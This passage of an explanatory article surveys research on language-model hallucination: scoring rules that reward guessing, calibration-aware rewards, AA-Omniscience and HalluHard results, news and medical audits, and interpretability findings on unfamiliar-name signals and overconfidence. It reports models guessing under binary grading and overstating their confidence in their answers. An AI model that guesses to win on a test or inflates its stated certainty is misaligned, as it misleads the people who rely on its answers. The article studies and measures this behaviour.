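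With an open rubric, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Stating the rule also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. The models generally abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

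At zero penalty, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The small gains in that column come from having a second try, and they don't show that abstaining can raise accuracy. The second column also shows that the check would have scored better even if the penalty of 1 had been hidden. The advantage of the open rubric is that a developer can use one system for both kinds of test without losing marks on either.

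The experiment has other limits. It covers one test of short factual questions, and the models ran on default settings, so it isn't a fair comparison between them. It also isn't certain which OpenAI model was tested. The paper names GPT-5, but the instructions in *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"* list GPT-5.2, with the same total cost of $2,778.56. Most importantly, nobody trained a model on the new scores. The results show which methods the scoring would favour, but developers might not adopt it, and a model that abstains well when told the rules might still guess when an ordinary user mentions none.

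### How a score changes a model

Tests influence models indirectly when developers use the results to choose a training method or a version to release. Binary grading can also enter training directly through reinforcement learning, where the usual reward for questions with a checkable answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

In a common form of this training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model answers a birthday question eight times, abstaining six times, naming a wrong date once and guessing the right date once. If the right date earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average is one-eighth, so training strengthens the lucky guess and weakens each abstention as much as the wrong date. The model may also learn that person's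 birthday, which doesn't help with anyone else's, but a habit of naming dates would probably carry over to questions about other people.

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were less well calibrated after post-training. This is the best-known sign that reinforcement learning can harm calibration, but it doesn't show that the finished model made more false statements. Vempala pointed out in a December 2025 talk on his work with Kalai that post-training reduced GPT-4's hallucinations as well as its calibration. OpenAI's comparison also can't separate the effect of binary rewards from that of human ratings.

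Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Then they asked it to state its confidence. They measured calibration error as the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

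Training with a binary reward raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other tests, accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model was right 53.9% of the time on those tests, about 46 points short of 100%, so its stated confidence was apparently close to 100% on nearly every answer. Binary rewards made the overconfidence worse, but most of it was there before this training began.

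### Ratings that favour assured answers

A program can't check the answers to many requests, such as explaining a rash or planning a database repair. For these, developers often use human ratings, in which people choose the better of two replies to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

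Raters can reward only what they notice. Suppose a rater compares two replies about Kalai's dissertation, one giving a title, a university and a year, and the other in which the chatbot says it doesn't know. If the rater checks the title and finds it's wrong, the second reply should win. If the rater is in a hurry or can't find the dissertation, the first looks more helpful. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices may learn to score specific, confident replies highly, and it will then do the same for questions that no human rater has seen. Raters may also prefer replies that agree with them, which matters more in longer conversations.

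WildBench's written grading scale similarly ranks a fair reply containing hallucinations above an unhelpful one. Damani and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jixuan Leng and colleagues as evidence that models become overconfident after reinforcement learning. Leng's team responded by including stated confidence scores in the reward model's training, which makes sense if the reward model is part of the problem.

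But human ratings also help. Kalai and colleagues list training on human feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucinations. Damani and colleagues mention a 2023 finding that, in models trained this way, the confidence stated in words was better calibrated than the models' underlying probabilities. Raters can recognise a popular myth much more easily than a wrong dissertation title, so their preference for confident answers probably does the most harm where they can't easily check the answer, as with obscure facts and unusual faults.

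### Rewards that pay for calibration

Changing the rewards might teach a model to be honest about its uncertainty instead of guessing. The simplest change is to give a small reward for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

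Damani and colleagues instead had the model give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives q = 0.6, the reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.6² = −0.36 when it is wrong, so the expected reward is 0.36. If it gives q = 1, the reward is 1 or −1, and the expected reward falls to 0.2. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is always highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true chance of being correct.

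Both parts of the reward are necessary. The squared gap, known as the Brier score, measures only calibration, and a model can get a perfect score by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that with a reward based on the Brier score alone, accuracy was below 1% and a small Qwen model abstained on about 94% of questions. Three other rewards gave accuracies between 63% and 68%.

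The model trained with the combined reward had a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 for the model trained with binary rewards. Its accuracy was 62.1%, less than a point below the other model's. On the six other tests, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the binary-reward model, but this is still large. A user who asked this model a new kind of question could easily see "80% sure" on answers that were right only 60% of the time. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

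Training one model to obey whatever confidence target the user sets is harder. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed when their model abstained about equally often at every target, and some researchers suspected that a single model couldn't learn so many levels of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to one step in the training program. The program subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group.

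Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, which are −0.5 and +0.5 from the average. With a penalty of 9, the distances are −4.5 and +4.5. Dividing by the spread turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the model gets the same training signal even though one penalty is nine times the other. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty usually had no effect.

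He and colleagues removed the division. But then the largest penalties dominated training, since each error at a target of 0.99 loses 99 points. To prevent this, they gradually shrank both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one at high targets as training went on. Shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change the break-even point.

The method worked on a small Qwen3 model. As the target in the instructions rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At the highest target, its accuracy was still about 9 points too low.

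Results were much better in mathematics than on obscure facts. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy generally met or exceeded the target. On a version of SimpleQA, it fell short by an average of 38 points, and a larger model did hardly any better. The training questions came from mathematics and HotpotQA, so the model had little training in recognizing when it had never learned a fact. Wrong birthdays and dissertation titles come from questions about obscure facts, like those in SimpleQA.

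### Whether users would accept more abstention

The main objection is that people come to a chatbot for answers, and if it often says "I don't know", they may switch to one that guesses. Developers would then have a commercial reason to keep rewarding guesses even if every leaderboard changed its scoring. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, which would be very irritating in daily use.

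Kalai and colleagues have a partial reply. Under an open rubric, they want a model to guess freely when errors matter little and hold back when they matter a lot, rather than abstain at one fixed rate. A model can also be careful without abstaining, by leaving out a doubtful detail, asking a question or saying that it is guessing. But they concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a chatbot would usually have to work out how much an error matters. They cite OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much better each is than the next.

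None of this measures what users prefer. Ratings of single replies can't show this either, because raters have no reason to mark down a reply if they don't notice its error, while a user may discover the error a week later. A useful study would compare people using a more cautious version of a chatbot with people using a less cautious one, and follow both groups long enough for them to find out which answers were wrong.

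The experiments do suggest that a model can abstain somewhat more often without withholding much that users want. When He and colleagues raised the target from a low level on the AIME problems, many wrong answers disappeared while the share of correct answers hardly changed. At higher targets the model also began to withhold correct answers, and the objection is stronger there, especially for someone who only wants a suggestion they can quickly check.

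## How often current models guess instead of admitting ignorance

AA-Omniscience, a widely quoted test, takes a point off for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 to measure how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know. The questions are difficult and cover 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. The model has to answer from memory, without searching the web.

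A chatbot that can search still needs memorized facts to choose its search terms. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about MCP in software. A model that hasn't learned that MCP stands for Model Context Protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on whatever it finds.

A second language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. An abstention counts as zero. Kalai and colleagues tried the same penalty on SimpleQA, taking off 1 point for each wrong answer.

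When the test came out, all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added new ones, leaving 3,000 questions in version 1.1 instead of 6,000. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one. Even so, the best models have clearly improved a lot in a year. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

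### What the hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score was 46, so it must have answered 22% wrongly (68 − 46) and abstained or been only partly right on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate is about 69% (22/32) because that rate is calculated only from the questions it didn't answer correctly.

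Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Its net score wasn't in the top three, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. The table compares Fable 5.1 with a hypothetical model that has Argon's rate and answers exactly 48% correctly.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
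| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if 48% correct | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

The net scores are equal, but Fable 5.1 answers 20 more questions correctly and makes about eleven times as many errors. Someone who wants ideas to check may reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but someone asking about a drug dose would probably do better with the other model, which leaves half the questions unanswered. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.1 would score 68 − 66 = 2 and the other model 48 − 6 = 42.

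*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article in a specialist publication, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly. That fits the model's reported net score of 13, allowing for rounding.

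A new model can also have a higher rate than an old one while making fewer errors. Suppose the old model gets 20 questions in 100 right, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 40/80, or 50%. If the new model gets 80 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 5, its rate is 15/20, or 75%. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and a model that knows more has fewer of these left, most of them probably harder.

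A model with very low accuracy can still achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard for the original questions, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The rate is therefore more useful for choosing a chatbot when considered together with accuracy.

Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Out of those 15 points, Fable 5.1 would earn about 8.4 and the model with Argon's rate about 9.6. So at least one prominent leaderboard gives developers some reason to train models to abstain, unlike most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025.

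### Changes from one model to the next

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, about three months after Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the two on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The share of all questions answered wrongly rose less, from 22.0% to 23.8%. For every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 got about 18 more right and 18 more wrong, so the net score stayed the same.

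Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests. Its *System Card* (2026) is the safety and performance report published with Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. On the published AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

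On Artificial Analysis's scale that would be 57, well above the 43 that Fable 5.1 scored on the full original test. Part of the gap may come from Fable 5.1's safeguards, which pass some questions to a weaker model. Another possible reason is that the model's training text, which runs to June 2026, included some of the answers, since the questions Anthropic used had been online since November 2025. Easier questions are a less likely explanation for a gap this large, because Artificial Analysis had said at launch that models did about equally well on the published questions and the full set.

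The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when it was uncertain.

OpenAI's models moved the other way. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate at the highest reasoning setting fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Most of the improvement in the model's net score therefore came from fewer wrong guesses rather than more knowledge.

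OpenAI published a much lower figure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that archived copies of the launch announcement show a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra of 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Both versions show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's rate halved within hours with no change to the model, so it depends heavily on how OpenAI measures it. It also can't measure the same thing as Artificial Analysis's 51%.

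These figures describe the previous generation of models. OpenAI has since replaced its model with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the model of that name as the company's most capable for general use. It would be risky to assume that either new model guesses less, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's last releases changed so differently.

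### Why tests of the same model disagree

The same model can have a hallucination rate of 2% on one task and 51% on another, because its errors depend on where the answer has to come from. AA-Omniscience tests recall of difficult facts. If the user pastes in a report and asks for a summary, the facts are in the context and the model can go wrong only by misreporting or adding to them. With web search, it has to find the right page, read it properly and report its contents.

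A model can get better at one of these tasks and worse at another. Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers from memory than its predecessor, but in about 4,100 simulated investigations that Anthropic ran, it misrepresented files, search results and earlier user messages significantly less often than previous Claude models did. In these investigations, other models put Mythos 5.1 in varied situations and scored its behaviour.

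Hallucination rates also depend on the topic. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without searching the web, had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers that mostly asks about subjects many web pages cover. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got 95.1% right, which is close to the highest possible score because about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong.

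Fan and colleagues also doubt that summary tests measure only hallucination, because a model that adds a true fact to a summary may just have ignored an instruction to keep to the supplied text.

### HalluHard and conversations of several turns

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness wants to testify that the mechanic said, the night before the alleged assault, that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The model has to say whether the court should admit the testimony.

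After the model replies, another language model plays the user, reading the conversation and writing a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so the model gives three replies in all. Each message tells the model to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge then picks out individual claims, looks for each cited source and reads it, even if it is a PDF. The judge counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim.

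Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks instead for invented software packages, imports and functions. A single one makes the whole reply count as hallucinated. The table shows the percentage of claims that were hallucinated in the first three subjects, and the percentage of replies in programming.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
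| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped a great deal on average, though GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still had a source that didn't support them. With search, GPT-5.2 had faulty references on 6.4% of its claims and unsupported content on 51.6%. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists will therefore miss the more common error, which is that the paper doesn't support the claim.

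The 85.6% for medical guidelines includes true claims with the wrong citation, so it isn't the share of Opus 4.5's medical claims that were false. Without search, the model had to cite documents from memory. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten replies, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

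More reasoning did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting tested. Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning produces longer, more detailed answers, with more opportunities for error.

They also asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things to see when the models would abstain. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for real but little-known items and for invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the real ones. An invented title doesn't appear in the training text, while a little-known paper may appear just enough for the model to produce a plausible answer. If that explanation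 is right, a chatbot that correctly abstains when asked about a fake drug could still make up the side effects of a rare one.

In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies. In the subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate also rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that the model builds on its own mistakes, which stay in the context.

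The repeated references are good evidence that some errors persist, but they don't show that earlier errors caused the whole rise, since at least 80% of the wrong references didn't reappear. Follow-up questions may have required finer detail, which models get wrong more often. To separate the two explanations, researchers could correct the first reply in half the conversations, ask the same follow-up questions in both halves and compare the error rates.

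In programming, the rate fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something, then narrowed to fixing one function or one slow query, which left less room to make things up. That should be mildly reassuring for someone fixing software with a chatbot, but HalluHard checks only whether the packages and functions exist. A reply that blames the wrong part of the program would pass if its code were valid.

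### Audits of everyday questions

Benchmark questions are deliberately hard, so they can't show how often ordinary users get bad answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, comes closer to measuring this. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to news questions. The answers came from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% of the answers had major problems with accuracy. The 20% figure is the closest to a hallucination rate, though it also includes out-of-date information.

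News is hard for language models because the facts may have changed since training, so the models depend on search. Medical knowledge changes more slowly, but a 2026 audit in the journal *BMJ Open* also found many poor answers. In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek 50 health questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated about half of the 250 answers as problematic, and about a fifth as highly problematic.

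They had worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so half is probably too high for everyday medical questions. Both audits also tested models that their developers have since replaced several times, so neither shows how today's versions would do. The *BMJ Open* researchers did record that the chatbots declined to answer twice in 250 questions.

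## Why a model fails to flag its own errors

The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit almost never declined a question, even when their answers were poor. A model can give a wrong answer without a warning in four ways. It may have no internal signal that the answer is missing, or it may have that signal and answer anyway. Its internal state may reflect uncertainty that its reply doesn't show. Or it may have already written the wrong answer and then generate text that supports it.

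### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

A model computes a long list of numbers for each token it processes. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to things a person would recognise, such as a mention of basketball. To find these patterns, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns. They can then strengthen or remove one pattern while the model is running and see whether the reply changes. If it does, the pattern helps to produce the reply.

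Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four kinds of name, one pattern was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name pattern responds to the invented player Wilson Brown, a film called "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

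The researchers then asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name pattern made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. It declined much less often when the researchers altered it so that it could no longer produce the pattern.

Strengthening the known-name pattern had the opposite effect. The model normally declined to answer questions about Wilson Brown, but now it invented facts about him. But across the 100 questions, this change reduced abstentions only slightly. All the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

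Ferrando and colleagues found both patterns in the base model, before post-training taught it to decline such questions. Pretraining apparently gives a model a way to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training connects this ability to declining to answer.

Researchers at Anthropic traced a similar connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. If the model continues the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". If a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Its "can't answer" patterns seem to be active by default in any chat. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, patterns for familiar names switch them off, and the model answers "Basketball".

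When the researchers activated the familiar-name patterns in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those patterns in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave odd, evasive replies such as "Hypothetical".

This is good evidence that the patterns affect whether the model answers, but they are only part of the explanation. The researchers had to make much larger changes than the model's normal activity would produce, and activating the unknown-name patterns wasn't enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. Both sets of experiments also used small models and questions about named people and things, whereas a question about why a checkout page keeps failing may not contain an unfamiliar name.

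### When nothing registers the gap

A model can recognize a name without having the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same question about a less prominent researcher, the model declined to answer.

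The familiar-name patterns were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model abstained here too. It seems that the familiar name had switched off the model's default of abstaining, and that no other signal indicated the paper was missing.

The same mechanism could explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested hallucinated more about real but obscure papers than about invented ones. It also suggests that asking about a rare side effect of a common drug is risky, because the drug's name would be very familiar to the model.

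A falsehood in the training text is even harder for a model to detect from its internal signals. If the model has learned that blue light causes bixonimania, the invented eye disease, then the name is familiar and an answer is available, as with a real disease, so a signal of familiarity can't distinguish the two.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a more general sign of uncertainty. For questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered, they examined the model's internal numbers just before each answer began. One pattern tended to be stronger before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, this pattern responds to statements that something is unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

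If we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, this pattern is stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This sign of uncertainty therefore gives some warning of the model's errors, but far from a complete one, since it is stronger before the right answer in roughly a quarter of such pairs.

### Answering in spite of the signal

Ferrando and colleagues excluded the questions that the model declined to answer, so every error in this test was a wrong answer the model gave. The uncertainty pattern was presumably active in many of these cases, but it wasn't enough to stop the model from answering.

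When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked about Batkin, patterns related to sport make the name of a sport more likely as the next token, while the "can't answer" patterns make an apology more likely. The model apologizes, but if the name were slightly more familiar, it might name a sport instead.

Post-training influences how readily a model answers instead of declining, and rewarding guesses will probably make it answer more often. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini answered about the same number of SimpleQA questions correctly and differed mainly in how readily they guessed.

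A model sometimes gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten small base models about the 2020 and 2022 occurrences of 100 recurring events. They put each question to each model 150 times and studied only the questions that the model answered correctly on several runs. On other runs, the same model got the same questions wrong. The wrong answers differed from one another more than the right ones did.

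In these cases the fact was available, but the model didn't retrieve it every time. The experiment can't show how common such errors are, because Ricco and colleagues selected questions that the model answered sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They also used base models, which haven't been trained on when to abstain.

### Uncertainty that doesn't reach the reply

Ferrando and colleagues asked the Gemma model whether it recognised a name, using the question "Are you sure you know…?" followed by the name and an instruction to answer yes or no. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the known-name or unknown-name pattern moved its answers only a little in the expected direction. The unknown-name pattern could make the model abstain on nearly every question, but it had much less influence on whether the model said it knew a name.

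The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that people and models are both overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, but that models may seem so partly because they fail to communicate the uncertainty they have.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The larger problem, hidden by these averages, is that the models' confidence didn't fall enough on hard questions.

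To measure this, Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model then predicts their age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within a certain number of years. US government life tables show what that probability should be. When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, and the true figure was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they averaged 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose too little as the questions got easier, as people's does. A user would therefore get the most exaggerated figures on the hardest questions, where a warning would be most useful.

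The models also picked round numbers. Michael and colleagues separate chat models from reasoning models, and 91% of the figures the chat models stated on LifeEval were multiples of 5%. People do this too, and the models presumably learned it from human writing.

Token probabilities have a serious weakness as a measure of confidence when a model reasons in writing before it answers, though they seem more direct than stated confidence. If the model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", it will almost certainly answer C, whether or not C is right, so the probability of C mainly reflects consistency with the model's own text. In the three models for which Michael and colleagues could make the comparison, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were often slightly less well calibrated.

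An answer already in the text may also inflate the confidence a model states. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) first asks only how confident the model is that it can answer a question, then asks for the answer separately. This significantly reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give one estimate before they reason and another afterwards. The first is the chance that the model can solve the question at all, and the second is the chance that its particular answer is right. The training improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. A user who sees only one percentage at the end of a reply can't tell these two kinds of uncertainty apart.

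### Agreement among repeated answers

Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. But a model can word the same answer in many ways, which makes agreement hard to judge. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford addressed this in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, using a measure they call semantic entropy.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times, each time in a new conversation, what an error code means, and gets ten differently worded replies. Five say that the disk is full, three that the network timed out and two that a licence has expired. The method puts replies with the same meaning into one group and then, in its simplest form, works out the entropy from each group's share of the replies, p:

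entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

= 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49

Now suppose that ten replies about a second error code are also worded differently but all say that the disk is full. There is only one group, so its share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If the method had compared wordings instead of meanings, the replies about each code would have had an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32, and the two codes would have looked equally doubtful.

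The second code might really mean that a cable is loose. In that case all ten replies are wrong, but the entropy is still 0. Farquhar warned in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that the method won't catch a model's consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, make the same point about all methods that look for disagreement among a model's answers.

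Semantic entropy is limited because it is meant to detect only some kinds of error. The method comes from OATML, an Oxford research group, whose *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) explains that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, and that there is no reason to expect all these errors to share one mechanism. The method should work well on the birthday questions, where DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three tries, but it would probably fail on bixonimania if a model had firmly learned the false claim.

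It could also fail if someone repeated the question within a conversation that already favours one answer. If the shop owner asked ten times why the checkout page was failing, with the discussion of her database still in context, the assistant might well blame the database every time.

Asking ten times is slow and expensive, so researchers trained simple mathematical models, called probes, to predict semantic entropy from a language model's internal numbers while it writes a single answer. The Decoder reports that the probes predicted it accurately. So at least some of the uncertainty revealed by repeated questions is already present in the model when it writes its first answer, even though the user sees only one assured reply.

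### Looking back on a bad performance

People who do badly on a quiz usually have some idea that they did. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of chatbots in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. In one study, people and chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. In another, they answered 22 difficult trivia questions by choosing between "more than" and "fewer than" a given number. They estimated their scores before and after the main round, without being told during it which answers were right. The table shows the averages.

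| | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (out of 20)** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia (out of 22)** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

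Gemini recognised, on average, fewer than one of the 20 sketches, then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. ChatGPT's estimate of its own score was good at first but much worse by the end.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes Cash's example of typical human behaviour, in which people who expect to get 18 questions right and get 15 might afterwards estimate 16. The article also says that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations, which is too strong. Claude Haiku lowered its estimate on the trivia questions and ended up within about half a question of its real score. Its estimate also improved in a further study with 30 questions about life at an unnamed university. People lowered their estimate too far on the trivia questions, to below the 11 correct answers they could expect from guessing.

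Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on how hard the task felt, for example whether they struggled to remember something, and that models have no such experience. The transcript may also contribute, because after 20 guesses it contains 20 definite answers, and their wording doesn't show which ones only narrowly beat the alternatives.

The study tested the free versions of the chatbots in 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are out of date. It is still useful because it measured recognition and self-assessment separately. ChatGPT was about as good as people at recognising the sketches but much worse at judging afterwards how well it had done.

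### Defending an answer already given

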